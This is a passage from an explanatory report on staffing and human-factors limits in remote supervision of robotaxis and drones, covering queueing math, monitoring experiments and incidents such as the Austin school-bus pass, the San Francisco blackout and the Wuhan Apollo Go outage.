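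The 2024 study uses real traffic counts instead of the ring road. It reconstructs a full day of traffic, Wednesday 1 August 2018, on the interstates of three Californian counties, which have 1,097 merge points. The table shows the results when a quarter of the vehicles are automated but can't communicate with one another.

| County | Most automated vehicles at once | Most supervisors needed at once | Average supervisors busy | Vehicles per supervisor, peak to peak |
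|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 3,406 | 24 | 7.2 | 142:1 |
| San Bernardino | 3,400 | 22 | 5.7 | 155:1 |
| Los Angeles | 5,067 | 32 | 8.1 | 158:1 |

The ratios are high because the supervisors do only one job, and only on interstates. They don't help with blocked lanes, crashes or passengers. The simulation also leaves out breaks and the time a person needs between tasks.

The gap between average and peak demand matters more for staffing. Los Angeles County needed eight supervisors on average but 32 at its peak, during a sudden afternoon spike. The Erlang formulas assume a steady request rate, so an operator must apply them to each hour separately and staff for the busiest one. Even then, a team sized from past traffic may be too small on a busier day.

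Supervising only the risky merges cut the peak number of supervisors in Orange County from 42 to 24. Cooperation between cars reduced the peak by 37 to 43 per cent in the three counties when three-quarters of vehicles were automated, but made no difference in Orange County when only one-quarter were. A single team for all three counties would also need fewer people than three separate teams, and Hickert and colleagues found that this saving grew as they required higher reliability.

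### Long calls and tired staff

In Erlang C, answer times vary, but very long ones are rare. With an average of one minute, only about one answer in 400 should last more than six. Real remote work includes crashes, police calls and frightened passengers, which can take much longer. If one request in a hundred from the 3,000-vehicle fleet takes 40 minutes and the rest still average one, the overall average rises from 1 minute to 1.39, and the offered load from 50 to 69.5. The team of 57 can then no longer keep up. Waymo's separate team for crashes and police keeps such calls out of the ordinary queue, but that team also needs enough people for its own peaks.

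The large team also has little spare capacity for requests that arrive together. If a power cut left 100 extra cars needing help at once, about seven people would be free, and clearing the backlog would take about 13 minutes.

The formulas also don't account for fatigue from hours of constant work. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The three people in the small fleet are busy 17 per cent of the time, but the team of 57 is busy 88 per cent of the time. To keep that below 70 per cent, the company would need 72 people, which would lower its ratio from 53:1 to 42:1. A larger fleet couldn't exceed 42:1 at that limit, because 70 per cent of a fan-out of 60 is 42. The similarity to Waymo's 43:1 is a coincidence, because the request rate and handling time in this example are invented.

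## How many machines can one person attend to?

The staffing formulas treat a supervisor as either busy or free, and assume that a free one will respond well. Experiments on human attention test that assumption. One such study, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025), conducted at Coventry University in England, gives a figure of five cars per person.

Bogg and Birrell recruited 24 experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). Each person watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the control desk, where a 50-inch screen showed the view ahead from every car as it drove round a simulated Coventry. Each car also had a timer showing how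 long it had been stationary, a text message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. Green meant the car was moving, amber meant it had made a stop that it predicted would be temporary, and red meant it could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average and usually for a harmless reason such as a red light. About once every ten minutes, each car had a harder problem that lasted 51 seconds on average. The car might request help, stay put after the light turned green, get boxed in at a junction or stop for no stated reason. The participant had to decide whether to hand the car to a second operator, and did no driving or advising. Most earlier experiments had mixed watching with helping, which Bogg and Birrell think is largely why estimates of one person's capacity ranged from two vehicles to twelve.

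They measured performance, workload and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in a scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. At a blocked lane, for example, a person might see a van, realise that it is parked, and expect an oncoming bus to reach the gap first. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, some participants micromanaged, handing over cars that needed no help.

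According to the paper's abstract, people could manage brief surges to nine cars without significant loss of performance, but the university's announcement describes a considerable drop. Both could be true if "significant" means statistically significant, because a visible drop among 24 people may not be. Supervising nine cars at once is best reserved for emergencies.

Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 mph covers about 175 metres in that time, so the study concerns noticing stranded cars and gives no evidence that one person watching five cars could prevent collisions. The figure of five cars per person also leaves out the second operator. If each car had six hard cases an hour, five cars would produce 30. If each case led to a one-minute handover, the second operator would be busy half the time, and the ratio would be five cars to one and a half people, or about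 3:1.

### What each extra machine costs

Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, found that people detected failures about as accurately with two simulated cars as with one, but reported a higher workload. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), Jing Feng adds that performance declines significantly at four. That is lower than the Coventry result, but how many cars a person can monitor depends on what counts as a failure and how much the display helps. The Coventry desk had timers, messages and coloured borders.

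Helping several cars at once is harder than watching them. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no remote-control experience to guide one to four cars that had all reached road works at the same moment. Participants had 120 seconds to get every car through by drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of waypoints, or choosing among paths that the car proposed.

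With more cars, people missed more requests and left stopped cars waiting longer. With more than one car, the cars also strayed 17 to 34 per cent further from the middle of their lanes. Average workload rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one car to 9.5 with four. Workload depended almost as much on the tool as on the number of cars, averaging 6.1 when people chose among proposed paths and 9.7 when they drew their own. At the default zoom, each car needed at least three choices or ten drawn paths. With four cars and two minutes, that leaves ten seconds per choice or three per drawn path.

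Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They also report that participants were most satisfied with two, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the satisfaction scale is good or bad, so this finding is weak evidence.

Supervising several machines is difficult partly because the supervisor has to switch between them. A person who turns from one car to another has to work out where the second car is, what it is trying to do and what has changed since the last look, then do the same on returning to the first. The time available to intervene also matters. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 people supervised one or three simulated ships and had either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. They performed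 worse with three ships, with less time and without decision-support software.

A sudden increase in the number of machines may be harder to handle than a large number that stays the same. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips in which one of 4 to 24 coloured drones vanished, and asked which colour had gone. When the number jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, people answered less accurately than when it stayed the same. A small decrease eased the workload somewhat, but people still tended to rate it at least as high as when they had already been watching the smaller number. This task is very different from supervising ships, but the result is a reason for caution about emergency plans that pass one supervisor's machines to colleagues all at once.

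The limit also depends on the kind of machine. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people watched one simulated vehicle at a time. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with a drone than with a car. Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on the ground, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. One person may therefore be able to monitor fewer drones than cars.

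### Fifteen drones to check, three to control

These experiments follow a method from military drone research, in which researchers give an operator simulated aircraft, add more until performance falls, and vary how much of the work the software does. Cummings divided the work into three loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission. An operator who has to work in the innermost loop has little attention left for a second aircraft. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that one person could control four or five vehicles with the two inner loops automated, and that work by Cummings and Guerlain put the limit for supervision at twelve. On the road, remote driving is in the innermost loop and approving a route is much further out.

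Porat and colleagues tested experienced military operators and found that how many drones they could handle depended heavily on the task. In the first study, five operators checked whether drones were working properly. They began with five drones and a paper checklist of 13 readings per drone. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators found the work exhausting within an hour. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and had the software flag abnormal readings. Operators noticed most faults in about five seconds and could check ten drones. After further changes to the display, they felt they were losing control only after the 17th drone, and Porat and colleagues put the efficient limit at 15. A new display then helped operators trace the cause of each fault much faster, but they could cover only ten drones because diagnosis took attention away from watching.

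Controlling what the drones did was much harder. Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. With better tools, a lone operator could manage three drones when the task was to watch a single building, but still missed 3 per cent of the vehicles that left, compared with 1 per cent for a team of three. However, the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the lone operator. With four drones, some operators ignored one of the video feeds.

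Two drones, however, could be easier to handle than one. When software linked a pair so that both followed the same target, operators kept it locked in view 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a single drone. The second drone gave them another angle on a scene they already understood. The number of separate scenes may therefore limit a person more than the number of machines. Feng warns, though, that one erratic driver can put two nearby cars in difficulty at the same moment, which is a risk of giving a supervisor cars on neighbouring streets to reduce the number of scenes.

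### Too little to do

Light work was one cause of the micromanagement seen with three cars at Coventry. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. One participant explained that a deliberate stop began to look like a fault as the seconds passed without news. A person supervising only three cars has more time to watch the timer and start to doubt. Each needless handover also occupies a second operator.

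People with little to do pay less attention as time passes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have studied it since experiments on radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partially automated driving, says that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes of a task, after which performance levels off. The effect is more likely when the task is undemanding and the events people need to notice are rare. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people detected 15 per cent fewer targets after half an hour of monotonous work.

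Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two explanations. Hancock blames the dull displays typical of laboratories, which leave people bored and without a sense of control. If he is right, a better-designed control room could solve much of the problem. Warm and colleagues think the cause is the shift from doing a task to supervising it, however good the display. In that case, a fleet operator would have to give supervisors something to do, such as more machines to cover.

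*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the few long experiments. Participants spent four hours supervising several simulated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and were distracted for almost half of that time. As the hours passed, they became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally reacted faster to the system's prompts, perhaps through practice. MIT News reported that some of the best performers were distracted for nearly a third of the session, and Cummings suggested that the aim should be enough attention at the right moments.

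Prompts therefore seem to protect people from some of the effects of boredom. Shorter periods of monitoring may also help, since Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of passive monitoring bored people more than five minutes did, though it made only a small difference to how well they intervened. But prompts don't help when the machine has not detected its own problem.

Boredom also means the best number of cars per monitor should change as the cars improve. Together, the five Coventry cars produced a hard case every two minutes. If each car needed a human only once an hour, the same monitor would have one case every 12 minutes, close to the rate in the busiest condition of the four-hour experiment. Five cars might then be too few to keep a person alert, although watching several scenes at once would still be difficult.

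### Trusting the machine's account

A supervisor with several machines has to rely on what each one reports. In the Coventry study, participants helped 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the car correctly assesses its own condition. But some of the hard cases were cars that had stopped without reporting a reason, and a supervisor who waits for a request will not help them.

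The amber border had a similar effect. Bogg and Birrell expected people to miss more stuck cars without it. To test this, they made one car in each trial stop for much longer than ten seconds without its border changing colour. Participants were instead more likely to intervene without the alert, whether or not the car needed help. The amber border had apparently reassured them that the car understood its situation. The altered stop was always that car's last in the trial, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference. Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should confirm when all is well and send no message when it is unsure, so that silence prompts the human to look.

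Overtrust could matter more in remote assistance, where the car often proposes the answer. Choosing among proposed paths was the quickest and easiest method for participants in Colley's study, but the simulation always offered at least one path that worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often a hurried assistant would approve a bad one. To measure that, a study would have to include bad proposals and count how many people accepted them.

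How a machine gets approval for its actions also affects how well operators perform. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and others in which operators of simulated vehicles searched for targets. Operators did better when the software proposed an action and waited for consent than when it acted unless they vetoed it in time, or when they did everything by hand. Under Germany's approval procedure, a stopped vehicle likewise waits for the technical supervisor's consent.

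### A few minutes in a simulator

The table shows how far most of these experiments are from a working shift.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Most machines at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogg and Birrell | 24 drivers new to monitoring | 15 minutes per fleet size | 9 cars |
| Colley and colleagues | 23 novices aged 18 to 28 | 2 minutes per trial | 4 cars needing help |
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring, then an intervention | 3 ships |
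| Porat and colleagues | 5 to 10 military operators in most tests | 4 minutes for the three-drone test | 20 drones to check, 4 to control |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 people online | 7-second clips | 24 drones |

Each Coventry trial lasted 15 minutes, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. The trials end at about the point where the vigilance decrement usually levels off, and they cannot show how people perform at four in the morning or on their fifth night in a row. Participants also knew that something would soon go wrong, because it did every few minutes, whereas a real supervisor may go a week without seeing a dangerous event. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, which may make people more willing to take risks or less likely to double-check.

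Training could raise the limits, but probably not by much for control tasks. Porat's operators had years of experience and still could not manage four drones. Veitch and colleagues found that professional navigators did no better overall than gamers. Colley and colleagues consider their results a best case, because their participants were young, alert and fresh, and the simulation left out latency.

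### Five in the laboratory, forty in a fleet

Commercial ratios of around 40:1 and the laboratory limit of five to seven cars apply to different jobs, so the higher ratio isn't necessarily reckless. The Coventry participants had to notice which car was in trouble. If a monitor looks at each car for three seconds in turn, a full round takes 15 seconds with five cars and two minutes with forty. With forty cars, the monitor would miss most of the 20-second stops used in the experiment.

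A remote assistant responds to requests from the cars instead of making these rounds, so the ratio of cars to assistants can be much higher if requests are rare. Forty cars that requested help as often as Coventry's would send 240 requests an hour, far too many for one person, but they would send 40 if each requested help once an hour.

An assistant who hasn't been watching lacks context that a monitor would have. A monitor may have seen a delivery van pull up and its driver walk off with a parcel, while an assistant has to work out what happened. This is tolerable when the car has stopped. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, point out that a minimal risk condition gives the remote human time to understand the situation. They doubt that anyone remote could make a useful difference in the first moments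 after a collision.

The experiments support giving an assistant one request at a time. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) found that situation awareness fell slightly as mental load rose, even in routine tasks, and they suggest that operators do nothing else while they resolve a request. Handling requests in turn need not make the cars wait longer. If two cars each need a minute of help, an assistant who deals with them in turn frees the first after one minute and the second after two. An assistant who alternates between them frees both at close to two minutes, or later once the time spent switching is included. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) note that operators' workload will depend on how their company handles a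 new request that arrives while they are resolving another.

Few experiments have tested people working through such a queue. *NAVI* (Chen, Korver and Phillips, 2025), a student project at Iowa State University, was designed to do so by varying how specialised the operators are and how long they wait between tasks, but it had reached only pilot testing.

Feng and colleagues propose moving the job back towards monitoring. Remote operators would receive more information and watch more closely, so that they could anticipate trouble before a car sends a request for help. The researchers expect faster responses and fewer bad decisions, but had not yet tested the approach when they announced it in March 2026. It would also be expensive, since at five cars per person a company with 600 robotaxis in service would need 120 people on duty, compared with 15 at 40 cars per person.

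## What goes wrong when supervision is remote and shared?

When remote staff help cars only on request, instead of watching them, somebody must be free to respond, the connection must work and the answer must be correct. All three have failed on public roads. The oversight ratio directly affects only whether somebody is free, although hurried staff may also make more mistakes.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

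At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which under Texas law means that other drivers must stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way did so before any other vehicle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes what happened next:

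1. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
2. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
3. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The Waymo had stopped correctly, but the human's answer set it moving again, and it passed the bus. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo did no worse than their drivers.

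All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt them. The car needed help interpreting a signal, as with the misread red light in San Francisco, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. With an empty lane ahead, there would have been nothing else to trigger a refusal.

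Neither a slow connection nor an agent without an American driving licence seems likely to have been to blame, though Markey's office also asks about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the average delay between Waymo's cars and its American staff is 150 milliseconds, far too short to hide stop arms that stayed out the whole time. The case also doesn't show that 43 cars per agent is too many, because the NTSB has not published how long the agent looked at the picture or how many other requests were waiting, and has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

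Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. On 10 December 2025 it notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Better software may reduce how often cars send agents questions about buses, but it can't stop an agent from misreading a picture.

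A wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have held an empty car a little longer. A company could require two agents to agree before a car moves off from such a stop. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars and 57 people, a second one-minute opinion on 2 per cent of requests would raise the offered load from 50 to 51, which would require only about one more person on duty. However, two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

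### Late pictures and lost connections

Markey's office also collected figures for latency. They are one-way delays, and a dash means that its report gives no figure.

| Company | Average delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to human, 80 back | – |
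| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. Over a link like Motional's, the two delays add up to 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about five metres. The driver's reaction time adds further delay. Motional's staff don't drive remotely, so its cars don't run this risk.

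Latency matters much less when a stopped car requests advice, because the car checks its surroundings again before it moves. While it waits, a cyclist riding at 12 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in the 250 milliseconds that an image takes to reach Waymo's overseas staff, and another 27 metres if the agent then thinks for five seconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from the human's thinking time, and the extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines makes little difference. Markey's office considers the longer overseas latency a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

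Losing the connection altogether is more serious. Several companies told Markey that cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach their remote staff in time. His office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system belongs at Level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for assistance. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for that condition, so that simply pausing in a traffic lane would not qualify.

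### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote human was driving, all at low speed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them:

- In July 2025, a car would not move forward. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, a remote driver took over after a request for help with navigation and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
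- In May 2026, a remote driver was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The first two cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both cars crashed despite this second human, perhaps because the monitors trusted the remote drivers or had too little time to intervene.

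A poor view of the surroundings is a likelier main cause than latency, especially for the hidden stump. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, which might turn a near miss into a scrape but hardly explains driving over a kerb. Tesla gave Markey no latency figures that would help settle the question.

Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports, about 14 per cent, involve remote driving. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because the company doesn't publish how often or for how long its staff do it. The share looks large for something Tesla calls a last resort, but remote driving also begins in awkward places, where any driver would be more likely to hit something. Successful interventions don't produce crash reports, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision is true by definition.

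Hiring more remote drivers would not obviously have prevented these crashes, because each driver already had only one car to drive.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction until somebody replied. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

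The table combines what Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
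| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because some of its own sites have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
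| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff had to retrieve a car by hand after at most 64 of them. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stopped vehicle, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

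The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy keeping the service running.

The emergency services had trouble reaching the company too. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls took effect six months later. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow replies to cars, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. A separate emergency team helps little in a citywide power cut, because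 both teams become busy at the same time.

Waymo was slow to release its figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company claimed the stoppage data were confidential, then published the totals three weeks later. It still withholds the location and length of each stop, which the city wants for disaster planning.

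Koopman described the episode to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars were following instructions that relied on agents being available. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says she wants federal rules that require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman adds in the same article that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

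Waymo has mainly tried to prevent the requests. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Waymo's explanation to the regulator leaves out how many agents were working that evening, so it is impossible to tell how much a larger team would have helped.

### How quickly a backlog grows

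The 3,000-car fleet from the staffing example shows how fast a team can fall behind. Normally each car asks for a minute of help once an hour, so the fleet sends 50 requests a minute. The 57 people on duty can clear 57. Suppose that an emergency makes each car ask every 12 minutes instead, which brings the total to 250 a minute. The backlog then grows at first by

250 − 57 = 193 requests a minute.

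The growth slows because waiting cars don't send new requests. About 1,300 cars are stuck after ten minutes and about 2,100 after half an hour. The number levels off at around 2,300, when the 684 cars still moving send only as many requests as the team can answer (684 ÷ 12 = 57). By then a stuck car waits about 40 minutes for a reply. The oversight ratio is 53:1 throughout, the same as when the service worked well.

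Even doubling the staff to 114 people would leave about 1,600 cars stuck, each waiting about 13 minutes. To keep up with all the requests, the company would need more than 250 people, a ratio below 12:1, and most of them would have very little to do on a normal day. Halving the requests instead of doubling the staff would also leave about 1,600 cars stuck, and each would wait longer. Doing both would cut the number to about 260 and the wait to little more than a minute. Waymo's choice to reduce requests is therefore sensible, provided that the cars can manage without the answers.

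The queue continues after the emergency ends. If requests fell back to one per car per hour, the original 57 people would need about an hour and three-quarters to clear the backlog. In San Francisco, too, the problems continued for about two hours after Waymo stopped offering rides, though other things also slowed the recovery, including traffic jams and the effort to bring hundreds of cars back.

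A smaller fleet of the same cars would cope much better. Three people supervising 30 cars can answer three requests a minute, and the same fivefold surge would bring only 2.5. The average wait would stay under a minute and a half. The small team has enough idle time to absorb the surge, while the team of 57 has little. The pooling that lets a large fleet reach 53:1 therefore also makes it more vulnerable when many cars need help at once.

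Even a surge much smaller than fivefold can overwhelm a busy team. Waymo's 7,000 crossings would average about 11 a minute if spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon. If every crossing had produced a one-minute request, on top of a normal load of 50, the team of 57 would have faced a load of about 61 and a queue that kept growing. Waymo hasn't published its real numbers. Many of its cars crossed without asking, which would make the load lower than this estimate, but the requests bunched together in the evening, which would make the peak higher.

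A company that operates in several cities can use its whole pool of agents for an emergency in one of them. But unless the company gives some requests priority, a car in Phoenix then waits in the same queue as the cars caught in an emergency in San Francisco.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m. and that the city's Apollo Go fleet had over 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of them failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) puts the fleet in the hundreds, which would make the share larger.

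Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and got out. A man surnamed Lu was stuck for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road while trucks drove past, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. His video showed the car's system repeatedly hanging up when he called for help.

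Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global mentions minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Stopping normally makes remote assistance safe, but in this outage it put cars at risk of being hit.

The police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. The unanswered calls don't prove that Baidu had too few people on duty, because a failed server or network could have both stopped the cars and cut off the help line. In that case, more remote assistants wouldn't have helped. Too few staff could also have made the consequences worse without causing the stoppage. The Wuhan incident does show that one fault can disable many cars at once, and that Baidu's arrangements for rescuing passengers didn't work for at least some of them.

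A mass stoppage may also require people on the street, and a remote oversight ratio doesn't count them. If a two-person crew takes half an hour to reach and move each car, ten crews need five hours to clear 100 cars. A company with plenty of remote assistants could still leave passengers waiting for hours.

China's regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles and told local governments to review safety, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis or starting in new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped while local officials investigated. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the industry-wide review ended in late June and that permits gradually resumed in some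 cities. By then, Apollo Go cars had begun to reappear in Wuhan, some with safety drivers, which returned those cars to a 1:1 ratio. Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause of the outage.

Other shared triggers are more ordinary, such as bad weather. Cars that run the same software in the same weather are likely to have the same difficulty at the same time. In November 2026, heavy rain left several Waymos stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

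### What the crash statistics measure

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record is good. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board. Waymo compares their crashes with the estimated number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
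|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the whole distance, that comes to 841 fewer crashes with injuries and 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also adjusts the human figures to reflect where its cars drive and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people never report to the police.

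An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports this. It counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in four cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in driverless operation. Over roughly 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

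Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that the comparison overstates the software's contribution. They argue that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from good sensors and automatic emergency braking. This is a fair point about what causes the difference, but passengers and pedestrians benefit either way.

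More important for supervision, these figures describe the cars and their human helpers together. The crash rate reflects both the crashes agents help prevent, for example by correctly telling a car that a road is closed, and those that follow an agent's wrong answer. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that the real question is how safe this combination is. Waymo's figures are decent evidence on that question. They show that a company with about 43 cars per agent can have a low crash rate, but not whether the rate would be lower with 20 cars per agent or stay as low with 80.

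The figures also leave out most of the failures described above, because Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. The car that passed the school bus hit nobody, so it isn't counted. Neither is the delayed ambulance, even if the delay harmed the patient. The moped rider who fell in San Francisco in 2024, after an agent misread a red light, would count only if the moped also hit the Waymo. The human figures follow the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out some of the harm that bad advice can do.

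Events on California's freeways show that a serious hazard can exist without any crashes. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them, although Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then recalled its cars over their handling of closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. Extra assistants might not have helped either, because a car that mistakes a closed lane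 for an open one wouldn't request help.

### Looking for the ratio's effect

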